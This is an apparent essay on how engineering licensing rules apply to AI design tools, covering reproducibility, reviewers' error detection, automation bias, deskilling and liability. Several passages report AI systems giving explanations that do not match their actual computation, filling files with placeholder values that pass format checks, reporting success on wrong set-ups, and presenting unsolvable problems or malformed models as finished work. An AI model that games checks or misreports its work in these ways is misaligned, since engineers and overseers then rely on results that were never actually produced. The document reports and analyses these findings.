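Anthropic traced some of the computations inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how the model had reached 95, its explanation gave the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. When the model had to find the cosine of a large number, its explanation sometimes included a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. Their method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so the calculation may still have taken place. When they gave the model a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that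 led there. When it needed the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning did match its internal computation.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a much larger test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints towards particular answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. For hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user, the overall rate was 53.9%.

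Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only about 28.6% of their final answers. An engineer who reads only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that the notes mention.

The exact rates are uncertain, since Young found that they changed by up to 12.9 percentage points when the same responses were classified differently. Exam questions with planted hints are also not much like design work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites research that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. That should make the steps of a long structural calculation more trustworthy than an explanation of a simple sum.

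The findings still suggest that it is safer to ask a tool for a result without mentioning the expected answer. If an engineer types "I expect about 15 metres" before asking for the pump spacing, the tool may return 15 because of the hint, with a calculation that only looks independent.

For much engineering work, the mismatch between the model's explanation and its actual method matters less than it first appears. Experienced engineers often guess a beam size and then write the calculation that justifies it. A reviewer checks the calculation, not whether the engineer thought of the steps in that order. Likewise, carrying the 1 is a valid way to show that 36 and 59 make 95, even if the model used a different method.

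The danger is that a tool gives reasons the engineer cannot check. If its only explanation is that 15 metres "suits the local ground", the engineer has nothing to test. British Columbia's standard makes most sense if it requires the engineer to understand the engineering reasons for the result, which they can test and then give as their own.

### Four meanings of "reproduce"

North Carolina's requirement could mean at least four things, some much harder to meet than others. The table applies each to the 8-metre beam in the office building.

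| What the engineer reproduces | For the beam | If a language model did the work |
|---|---|---|
| The same text | Run the prompt again and get the same report word for word | Often impossible with a commercial service |
| The same calculation | Put the same load and span into wL²/8 and get 80 kNm | Easy if the tool gives its inputs and formulas or saves a script |
| The same conclusion by another method | Size the beam from published tables and arrive at the same section | Realistic if there is only one right answer |
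| Confirmation that the design meets the requirements | Check the strength and sag of the section the tool chose | Usually possible with ordinary analysis |

Most design problems have more than one right answer. Two competent engineers might design different frames for the same office building, and both could be safe. If "reproducing" a result meant arriving at the same layout, either engineer would fail when tested against the other's design.

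### A truss that is hard to find and easy to check

One problem in *Statistical Firefly Algorithm for Truss Topology Optimization* (2026) is to find the lightest truss that can be made from 39 possible bars connecting 12 joints. A firefly algorithm generates random trial designs and moves the poorer ones towards the better ones. The algorithm is not a language model, but its steps are similarly hard to retrace, and British Columbia's advisory covers older AI methods as well as new ones.

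Each of the 39 bars can be present or absent, so there are 2³⁹ (about 550 billion) possible layouts, not counting differences in thickness. A computer that analysed 1,000 layouts a second would need about 17 years to try them all. An engineer could not retrace the search by hand, and a new run with different random numbers would follow a different path.

The highest stress in the winning truss layout is 20.000 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch) against a limit of 20, and the largest movement is 1.440 inches against a limit of 2. An engineer can confirm both figures by entering the chosen bars into a standard program and running a single ordinary analysis, without knowing how the firefly algorithm works. Several other researchers have found the same layout, so in this case an engineer could also reach it by another method, but few real projects have been studied so thoroughly.

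The engineer still has to decide what to check. The stress limit in this problem is the same for stretched and squeezed bars, so it does not account for buckling, which probably brought down the Hartford roof. The buckling formula for Hartford's bars gives a stress of π²E/(L/r)², where r measures how far a bar's cross-section spreads from its centre. A steel bar with E of 29,000 ksi and L/r of 170 would buckle at about 10 ksi, half the stress the search allowed. An engineer who checked only the two limits given to the search could approve a truss that would buckle.

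The same separation between proposing and checking works for language models. Luo and colleagues had a model propose beams, trusses and frames for 44 test cases, then tested each design with a finite element solver and a code checker. Without feedback from these checks, 56.8% of the designs complied with the programmed limits, and dividing the work among several AI agents did not raise that rate. When the system returned each violation to the model for correction, compliance rose to 98.6%. About six of the 440 runs still failed, all of them frames. The system marked those designs as failed and left the decision to the engineer.

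Luo and colleagues also had the system show the user the dimensions, supports and loads before each analysis, because a language model may confuse a beam's span with its total length, and the solver would then correctly analyse the wrong beam. Somebody who knows the building has to check that preview.

*Frontier-Eng* (2026) is a set of 47 engineering problems for AI agents, including finding the lightest truss or tower that stays within its limits. The agent cannot alter the program that scores its designs, and the scores come from that program's records, not from the agent's report. Engineers should take the same precaution on real projects and accept a tool's report that its design passed only if they can see the result from a separate checking program.

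Confirming a tool's result also supports only some claims about it. An engineer can confirm that a truss meets its requirements and weighs a certain amount, but this does not show that the truss is the lightest possible. An engineer who has only checked the design should leave that claim out of the report.

### A workable reading of North Carolina's rule

The board cannot sensibly have meant that engineers must regenerate the same text. Running the prompt again would use the AI program, and the guidelines require engineers to reproduce the output independently of any such program. The board probably did not mean that engineers must arrive at an identical layout either, since that would prohibit a safe truss merely because a human would have designed a different one.

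The rule becomes workable if reproducing a design means confirming, without AI, that it meets the project's requirements. The board's chair, Brenda Moore, seemed to have something similar in mind in NCBELS's *The North Carolina Bulletin* (2025). Moore encouraged engineers to work with people who know AI software on ways to "review, validate and document" its outputs, and did not mention repeating the work. PEGNL likewise relies on independent review of a language model's output, not repetition of its work.

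North Carolina's guidelines, however, mention validating outputs separately from reproducing them, so the board may have wanted something more. The word "capable" suggests that the engineer might need to confirm every design and also be competent to produce an acceptable design for the same job by conventional methods, without actually having to do so. For the truss, that design could be heavier and have a different layout. The chemical engineer with the CD-ROM would fail this test, because someone with no training in highways could not design an acceptable highway without the disc.

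Under this reading, engineers can also explain a design whose origin they cannot trace. If a licensing board asks why the truss has a particular diagonal, the engineer can remove it from the model, rerun the analysis and show which bars become overloaded. That answer depends on how the truss carries its load, so it holds whether or not the AI tool's own explanation reflected how it produced the design.

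The rule is much stricter for outputs that no ordinary analysis can confirm. Engineers and Geoscientists BC gives the example of AI that assigns assessment scores to a large set of data, where full verification before a decision may be impossible. If a tool grades the cracks in 10,000 photographs of a bridge, no equation can confirm the grades, so the engineer can only check them by inspecting the cracks or photographs independently. Under North Carolina's rule, an engineer who cannot check all the grades this way should not seal them as findings, but could still use them to decide which parts of the bridge to inspect first.

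## Do engineers catch a tool's errors, and how do they learn to?

Checking a design that a tool produced protects the public only if the engineer notices the errors in it. Researchers have tested this much more often with doctors than with engineers. The best experiment on practising engineers is older than current AI, and most of the participants missed the error.

### A planted mistake in a catapult

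Savoie and Frey (2012), in *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, gave 54 engineers at Draper Laboratory, a US engineering company, a computer simulation of a small catapult. The engineers had a median of 12 years' experience. They had to choose seven settings, such as the launch angle and the number of rubber bands, to land a ball close to a target 2.44 metres away.

The researchers had swapped the masses of the magnesium and aluminium throwing arms in the simulation. An aluminium arm is heavier and should throw the ball less far, but in the simulation it threw farther. The engineers knew only that they should treat the simulation as if a colleague had sent it. Afterwards, 15 of the 54 (28%) identified the arm as a problem before the researchers revealed that there was one.

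Whether the engineers found the mistake depended heavily on how they explored the settings. Half of them changed one setting at a time, and 14 of these 27 found it. The other half followed a standard statistical plan in which any two runs differ in four of the seven settings, and only one of these 27 found it. An engineer who changes only the arm can predict a shorter throw and notice if it is longer instead, but if the ball, the angle and the rubber bands change too, the engineer has to estimate four effects and add them up. Knowledge of physics also helped, but Savoie and Frey estimated that an engineer using the statistical plan would need to score more than two standard deviations above average in it to offset the plan's disadvantage.

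The 28% comes from one mistake in one simulation at one company, so it is not a general detection rate. The finding about method is more useful, because an AI tool often delivers a whole design at once, making any single result hard to predict. Savoie and Frey recommend spot checks simple enough for the engineer to have a firm expectation of the result beforehand.

The engineer still has to choose the right input to change. Suppose a program has wrongly treated the ends of the 8-metre office beam as fixed. Doubling the load still doubles the bending moment, and lengthening the span to 10 metres still raises it by 56%, both of which are correct. The mistake shows up only when the engineer sets the ends to fixed. The moment at the middle should then drop to a third, but it stays the same.

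### People who know to look

Engineering students did much better in a more recent experiment, perhaps because they knew that some answers might be wrong. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 students four of OpenAI's GPT-5.1's solutions to multiple-choice problems in mechanics and electromagnetism. Two of the solutions were wrong. The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgments (7.9%) and rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). Students who used AI more often did somewhat worse, but this may be because weaker students use it more.

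Half the solutions in that test were wrong, far more than a reviewer would expect from a good tool. If the tool were wrong once in 100 answers and the students' rates still held, a reviewer would reject about 21 of the 99 correct answers and would usually reject the wrong one too. Only about one rejection in 24 would be justified. A reviewer who finds that nearly all their rejections are mistaken will probably start rejecting fewer answers.

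In a survey of more than 400 engineers and students by the company Omni Calculator, nearly nine in ten said they verify AI output before relying on it, according to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026). But people verify in different ways. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) sorted students' descriptions of how they verify an AI answer. About a quarter solved the problem again themselves, nearly a third traced the AI's steps, and only about 6% solved the problem first and then used AI to check their work. Tracing the steps is less reliable than solving the problem independently when the error is in an assumption.

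Experience doesn't always make designers more sceptical. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), a study of an AI aid for designing gear trains, a novice chose the AI's top suggestion because they lacked knowledge about gears. One experienced designer also kept choosing the top suggestion, and became frustrated when the model rated all the options equally. These are only two people, but the rule relies on engineers like the second.

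### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own knowledge or contrary evidence. In 1990, NSPE's panel worried that a program's past success would encourage this bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues recreated that situation with 27 radiologists.

The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

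Sánchez points out that real systems make far fewer errors and that these readings had no consequences for patients, so the drop may be smaller in practice. But the high error rate also gave the radiologists plenty of reason to be suspicious, and many still followed the advice.

People may also miss what a tool leaves out. Ten British breast-screening readers examined cases in which an AI system had failed to flag a cancer. Their median cancer detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study is small, but it is the closest medical parallel to Engineer A's missing safety features and Sleipner's unchecked wall.

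Training did not prevent the problem in another experiment that Sánchez describes. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The experiment had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect. In a further study, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert, so the weakness is not specific to machines.

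### How far does this apply to engineers?

Much of the research on automation bias used people who knew little about the task or had little reason to care about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies of reliance on AI had recruited lay people or online crowd workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four negative studies gave experts tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine positive studies also did, but found much weaker evidence of bias. An engineer whose licence is at stake presumably checks more carefully than a crowd worker paid a few cents per answer.

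A recent experiment supports this more moderate view. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall. The experts abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong AI estimate at a rate of about 7%, and those with more experience relied on the AI less.

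Experts can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, performed no better with them. Like the students who rejected correct solutions, an engineer might overrule a correct beam size and replace it with a worse one.

Engineers have some advantages over radiologists. They can run a second analysis, and a colleague or a building department may look at the drawings later. But checking a design takes much more work than looking at an image again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. That result probably applies to engineering better than any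 percentage from mammography, because redoing part of a design takes more work than most checks.

### Time pressure and measures that help

Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathology experts a time limit for half of the images. Under the time limit, the experts did not give in to wrong AI estimates more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. They also relied on the AI more in general. Other research on time pressure is mixed, and some studies find that people rely on automation less when rushed.

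An engineer with 40 new sheets to review each day is under that kind of pressure all week. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, a preprint on oversight in construction, argues that human control fails wherever it is specified "without being sized". That claim is too broad, given the studies in which experts did well, but a firm that requires review should work out how many hours the review will take.

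Some aids help people judge when to rely on AI. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users who had to answer reflective questions from the AI became more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones. Displaying the AI's confidence also helped. Displaying its past performance seems to have backfired, because users then relied on it more even when it was wrong. A firm that tells reviewers about its drafting tool's excellent record could make them less careful.

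Giving the reviewer a second AI's comments may not help them catch serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a controlled study in which expert software developers reviewed code with AI-written reviews. They found more minor faults but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The AI reviews had redirected their attention. On a set of drawings, a long list of inconsistent labels could similarly distract an engineer from a wrong assumption about the soil.

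A firm might instead send engineers only the items on which the AI has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. When people could see the AI's two most likely answers, they scored 17 percentage points higher on the questions it had answered correctly, but did not improve significantly on those it had answered wrongly. Using the AI's confidence to choose what to review therefore helps less if the reviewer also sees its answers.

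Engineers probably do best to form an expectation before looking at a program's result. An engineer who has written down "about 80 kilonewton-metres" for the office beam will notice when the program gives 26.7. To reduce automation bias, Savoie and Frey required every participant to predict each result, so their experiment cannot show how much predicting helped. Predicting isn't enough, though, because 39 of the 54 participants still missed the mistake.

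### Fewer errors, weaker review

The safety of a building depends on how many errors the tool makes as well as how many the reviewer catches, so careless review does not always make buildings more dangerous. Suppose an older tool makes 10 errors in a set of plans and the reviewer catches 80% of them, so 2 remain. A better tool makes only one error, but the reviewer has become less watchful and has just a 30% chance of catching it. On average, 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7 errors remain.

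| Tool and reviewer | Errors made | Share caught | Errors left on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool, watchful reviewer | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Older tool, less watchful reviewer | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Better tool, watchful reviewer | 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| Better tool, less watchful reviewer | 1 | 30% | 0.7 |
| Better tool, no review | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The plans are safer than before even though the review is worse. A watchful reviewer would have made them safer still, leaving only 0.2 errors.

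These figures are illustrative but plausible. The 30% is close to the share of engineers who found the mistake in the catapult. *Error control in member design*, a computer model of how engineers design and check a steel rafter, found that checks which catch 60% to 90% of errors improve safety most. Real detection rates are harder to predict. In *Human error in structural reliability IV*, a 1985 study, practising structural engineers checked wind-load calculations containing planted errors. The results suggested that existing formulas for how well checking works were too simple.

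The comparison changes if the better tool's remaining errors are more serious. If each does three times as much harm, the expected harm is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, slightly more than the older tool's 2. The two tools break even when each of the better tool's errors does about 2.9 times as much harm.

Even if the better tool's errors are harder to see, fewer of them remain after review, because the tool makes only one error and the reviewer misses two of the older tool's. But builders and inspectors also look at the plans later. Suppose they catch 70% of the older tool's obvious errors and none of the better tool's subtle ones. Then an average of 0.6 errors from the older tool reach the finished building, compared with 0.7 from the better tool.

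Some evidence suggests that AI errors can be subtle. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that a model can recognise that a problem has no solution and still present it as solved. In *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (2026), an AI's advice on wiring a home heat pump was plausible but left out requirements of the electrical code. In *What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?*, Rustell (2026) imagines a retaining wall that passes every calculation, but an engineer with decades of experience of London clay sees the site photographs and distrusts the ground. Rustell runs an AI company and the scene is invented, but it is a fair example of a fault that a checklist would miss.

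A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. Two people who each catch 30% of errors would together miss 49% (0.7 × 0.7), reducing the better tool's one error to 0.49 on average. In the rafter model, two separate checks were often enough to nearly eliminate structural failures from human error. Real reviewers are less independent than the calculation assumes, because an error that is hard for one to see is usually hard for the other.

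For most AI design tools, nobody seems to have published both the number of serious errors and the share that engineers catch in ordinary work. Without both figures, a firm cannot tell which row of the table applies to it.

### Learning to expect the right answer

The engineer who expects 80 and sees 26.7 learned what to expect by sizing beams, getting some wrong, and having a senior engineer correct them. Beginners' tasks like these are among the easiest to give to AI. If AI takes them over, firms may eventually lack engineers who can review its work.

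*AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* (Prevatt, 2026) is a *Structure* magazine article by a professor of civil engineering at the University of Florida. Prevatt argues that engineers develop judgment when they stay with a problem from design through construction and see how the structure performs. For decades, firms have divided this work into separate tasks that they can check, outsource or automate, and Prevatt sees AI as continuing that process. The firm keeps the drawings and calculations, but its engineers learn less from one project to the next. Nobody notices this on any single project because the work still meets the immediate requirements.

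The argument is plausible but hard to test, because even if it is right, firms will appear to perform well for years. Prevatt's main example is also an imperfect fit, since it shows a failure to use knowledge that engineers already had rather than a failure to develop judgment. After a tornado struck Lubbock, Texas, in 1970, researchers found practical ways to strengthen houses, but code writers and builders never adopted them systematically.

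If Prevatt is right that continuity matters most, keeping AI away from junior engineers would not solve the problem. A graduate who uses AI but follows one building from first sketch to finished frame might learn more than one who calculates beams by hand for twenty buildings without visiting any.

Early-career engineers have similar worries. In *Human Expertise and AI in Civil Engineering*, Volpe, Simmons and Beddoes analysed interviews, surveys and journals from 17 US civil engineers with up to ten years' experience. All 17 regarded AI as a tool, not a replacement for engineers. One feared that engineers would use it as "essentially a crutch"; NSPE's panel had also used the word "crutch" about CADD in 1990. Participants also worried that future engineers would not fully understand the fundamentals.

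One engineer in the study preferred to do the work themselves because they found that reviewing AI output took just as long. That engineer still gets practice, but will have less reason to work this way as the tools improve. The study collected opinions from a small group and did not measure anyone's skill.

### Do people lose skills they already have?

The best measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues, whose 2025 study Sánchez also reviews, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

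This drop is worrying, but the study wasn't randomised, and differences in the patients or the season may explain part of it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

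| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The Norwegian trial's comparison was planned in advance, which makes it somewhat stronger than the Polish study, but its results don't rule out a modest decline. The trial also counted only the larger growths, which are presumably harder to miss.

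Neither study addresses the main worry about junior engineers. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, whereas a graduate who has never sized a beam has no such skill to lose. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Doctors who trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The result is encouraging, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. A doctor can also inspect a growth that the AI marks immediately, while an engineer who accepts a wrong support condition may not find out for years.

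### Did calculators and CADD do any harm?

Engineers have worried about new tools before. Prevatt reports that senior engineers tend to regard AI as another tool like the slide rule, the calculator or finite element software, as long as it does not replace independent judgment. Clayton (2026), in *Exploring the Promise and Potential Pitfalls of AI in Structural Engineering*, notes that design software has sized ordinary members for decades, which lets engineers concentrate on more complex work.

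This is reasonable evidence that engineers can give up a lot of arithmetic and still have good judgment, but weak evidence that nothing was lost, because nobody seems to have measured engineers' judgment before and after calculators or CADD arrived. Clayton observes that licensing boards regularly cite engineers for violations caused partly by not knowing their design software well enough. When the Sleipner platform sank, its builder could replace the design on time because some engineers still knew how to do the work by hand.

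Whether AI takes away more of junior engineers' training than the calculator did depends on which part of routine work taught them judgment. An engineer with a calculator still has to decide that the beam's ends are free to rotate and choose wL²/8 before multiplying. An AI tool can choose the supports, the formula and the steel section as well. Juniors seem more likely to have learned judgment from choosing the supports and having someone correct the choice than from the multiplication, so AI could take away much more of their training than the calculator did.

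Clayton argues that students should begin by treating AI as an expert that helps them learn, and gradually become the experts who check it. The habit of solving a problem before consulting the tool may not develop by itself. In the second survey of *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, still only about 5% of students solved the problem first, although the share who solved it again afterwards had risen to about 29%. A firm could require its graduates to size some beams by hand before they see the tool's answer, then have a senior engineer go through the differences with them. Somebody would have to pay for those hours, and a client who knows that the firm uses AI will probably expect a lower fee.

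## Why should judgment stay with the engineer if the tool performs better?

Training graduates to check a tool is worth the money only if their checks improve the design. Suppose that, across thousands of buildings, frames designed by a program alone failed half as often as frames designed by engineers using the same program. Keeping judgment with the engineer would then make buildings more dangerous, even though the first canon of NSPE's Code requires engineers to hold public safety paramount. The 1998 sentence that technology must "never" replace judgment makes no exception for technology that performs better.

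NSPE's panel did not need an exception for better-performing tools in 1990 or 1998. CADD systems followed fixed procedures, and the CD-ROM offered standard designs for the user to select. Neither could detect when the usual method was wrong for a particular site, so the public lost nothing when the panel refused to let them replace an engineer's judgment.

Kassabian and Lim (2024), an engineer and a lawyer, already ask when it will become unethical or illegal *not* to use AI. They borrow an argument made for self-driving cars, that a technology need not be perfect, and that once it is demonstrably better than most people, society is safer if everyone uses it. The objection to leaving judgment with the engineer goes further and says that if the tool is better than the engineer, letting the engineer overrule it may be worse than accepting its result.

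### How well AI does design work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. They gave the briefs to AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent succeeded if its work was at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would have accepted it.

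In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, about twice that of the next best model in its table.

The index includes computer-aided design, architecture, product design and interior design, alongside video, music and games, but no projects in civil, structural, mechanical, electrical or chemical engineering. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires contact with the client or a team. Evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, which is enough to see that a floor plan doesn't match the sketch but not to check a steel frame. A client might accept drawings of the office building with the beam ends modelled wrongly.

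Engineering tests are smaller, but some of their results support the objection more directly. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, gave agents eight building-engineering tasks that engineers had already completed, five of them about operating and controlling building systems. With clear instructions, the agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and the engineers 84. The agents took about 9 minutes per run, while the engineers had reported 8 to 160 hours per task. The agents met every passing threshold in 79% of runs. The engineers' success rate was 100%, but only because the researchers kept only tasks on which the engineer's own result passed.

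One of the eight tasks was to model how a heat pump performs when cooling. The engineer's method scored 94.4. In 11 runs, agents examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature, found a low-temperature operating mode that the engineer's method did not account for, and scored at least 99.5. Deciding that the usual method does not fit the data is engineering judgment on almost any definition, and in these runs the agents did it better than the engineer. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the engineer's workflow, 15 of 18 runs followed it step by step and also scored 94.4.

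*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that redesigned a magnesium stent by changing about 1,650 values in its CAD model. With at most 15 simulations and $19 of model use, it cut the strain measure it was minimising by a third. An industrial optimisation program starting from the same design reduced it by a tenth. A person still had to write the simulation set-up, because weaker models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

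In structural analysis, an AI agent's success depends heavily on the tools, instructions and checks it is given. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on analysing frames, beams and trusses from written descriptions. With only generic tools, agents produced a structural model in 87% of attempts, but the model matched the reference in only 25%, and only 22% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. With specialised instructions and checks, the overall success rate rose to 82.9%, and the best AI model reached 97.3%. When agents had to work from images or CAD files, the success rate was 53.2%.

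Those tests used models older than the current best and covered the analysis of a structure that somebody else had chosen. Drawings seem to be a persistent weakness. In *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026), agents working on real construction documents often failed because they could not find the right sheet. *CADWorld* (2026) tested seven agents on 200 mechanical-design tasks in an ordinary CAD program and found that they were much better at operating the software than at completing the engineering work reliably.

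AI already outperforms engineers on some well-defined tasks, though none of this shows that it can take an office building from the client's first meeting to finished drawings better than a structural engineer can. But the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, so the rule needs a justification that would still hold if AI improved further.

### When a check stops helping

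The most common justification is that the engineer makes the result more reliable by catching what the tool misses. Whether this is true depends on how many of the tool's good decisions the engineer spoils, as well as how many bad ones the engineer corrects.

Suppose a tool makes 100 design decisions and gets one wrong. An engineer reviewing them has a 30% chance of correcting the wrong one, but also replaces two of the 99 good decisions with bad ones. The design then contains 0.7 + 2 = 2.7 errors on average, compared with one if the engineer had changed nothing. The review would reduce errors on average only if the engineer spoiled fewer than one in 330 good decisions.

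That comparison is a little unfair to engineers, because some errors do more harm than others. An engineer who wrongly rejects a sound beam will usually replace it with a heavier one, which wastes steel but rarely hurts anyone, while catching a beam with a third of the strength it needs may save lives. Review can therefore be worthwhile even if most of the engineer's changes are mistaken, as long as the mistakes are on the safe side. This argument is weaker where there is no obvious safe side, as with the walls of the Sleipner platform.

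People can also catch some current failures without having better judgment than the tool. When a weather service or simulator was unavailable, several agents in Jiang and colleagues' tests filled the required files with placeholder values. Nine such runs on the weather task passed the format checks and scored 50 points. An engineer who asks to see the simulation record will find that nobody ran the simulation, even if the engineer could not have produced a better design.

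A second AI could in principle do this checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. To catch this, the judge had to open and inspect the 3D file, which AI agents were still poor at.

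But a better judge could close that gap, and people are also far from perfect checkers, as the experiments with planted errors showed. The reliability defence is an empirical claim, and it may already be false for some tasks, such as the heat pump model. A licensing board that relied on it alone would have to drop the rule task by task as the evidence changed.

### Does accountability require judgment?

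ASCE's objection that AI "cannot be held accountable" doesn't depend on whether the engineer or the AI has better judgment, so improvements in AI don't weaken it. However, the objection doesn't specify what the accountable person has to do.

After a collapse, somebody has to compensate the victims, and that requires only a party with money or insurance. A car maker can owe damages for a defective brake even if nobody at the company was careless. Legislators could treat a structural design the same way and make the software company or the building's owner pay for any failure, even if no engineer had judged the design.

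Kassabian and Lim point out that software companies disclaim all liability for their products' output in the terms of use, and that the engineer's firm remains responsible for errors in the sealed documents. Legal 500's *Addressing The AI Liability Gap In Construction Contracts* (2026) notes that none of the construction industry's standard contract templates allocates liability for AI. It suggests clauses under which whoever uses the AI must review its output, meet the same standard of care as before and compensate the other party for losses the AI causes. Some infrastructure owners have begun to add their own AI provisions, according to the ACEC Research Institute.

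Legal 500 justifies these clauses by the principle that whoever controls a risk should be responsible for it. The principle supports the engineer's liability only while the engineer has real control. If an engineer seals a design that they could neither improve nor sensibly reject, the company that built the tool would bear the risk under the same principle.

Insurance is a useful test because insurers lose money if they misjudge who controls a risk. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, published optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. These apply to general liability policies, which usually exclude professional services anyway, so they matter less to a design firm than exclusions in its professional liability policy would. In National Law Review, *The AI Exclusion Wave* expects exclusions to spread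 to professional liability policies, and *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that one insurer, Hamilton Select, already excludes professional claims involving "any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence by the insured".

Read literally, that wording gives an engineer no credit for judgment. Someone who spent two days checking an AI-generated drainage design would be as uninsured as someone who sealed it unread. Other policies may still cover the loss. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that many AI-related losses remain within traditional cover. The same National Law Review article offers a medical example that contrasts with Hamilton's exclusion. If a doctor reads an AI-written note and misses an error, professional liability insurance should cover the claim, but if the note triggers a prescription with no human involved, it is unclear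 whether the claim is a professional one. On that view, the doctor's participation is part of what the insurer agreed to cover.

Insurers have a reason to be cautious even about a tool that is better than people on average. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that a mistaken professional judgment affects one matter, while an AI system can repeat the same mistake for every customer. Suppose 1,000 engineers each design a building, and each has a 1% chance of making a serious error. About ten buildings will be faulty, and very rarely more than 20. Now suppose one program designs all 1,000, with a 0.5% chance of a flaw that affects every one. The average falls to five, but there is a 99.5% chance that no buildings are faulty and a 0.5% chance that all 1,000 are. Using many separate engineers protects against that second outcome, though using different AI systems might too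 if their errors were independent.

Courts usually ask whether an engineer took as much care as a competent engineer would have. The legal and insurance professionals the ACEC Research Institute interviewed said that liability comes from failing to take reasonable care, not from using AI. But what counts as reasonable care can change. The institute expects firms may one day have to explain why they did *not* use an AI-assisted review. If competent engineers come to accept a tool's designs because the designs are better, an engineer who overrules the tool may have to justify that too.

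Compensation therefore does not require human judgment. Professional discipline does require some, because the threat of losing a licence makes engineers careful only about things they can change, such as whether to accept a design, what evidence to ask for and where a tool may be used. An engineer who signs whatever arrives can be blamed, but makes no decisions that the threat could improve. Accountability is a reason to keep a person with the power and knowledge to refuse a design or a tool, but NSPE's position statement on responsible charge requires more than that.

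### What the engineer knows about the job

Engineers also know things that are never written in the brief. An engineer who has worked with a local steel erector may know that the crew will bolt only the webs of the beams, whatever the drawing shows. Engineer A had watched the groundwater site for over a year. The Remote Labor Index tests little of this knowledge, because every project came with a brief and files sufficient to complete it.

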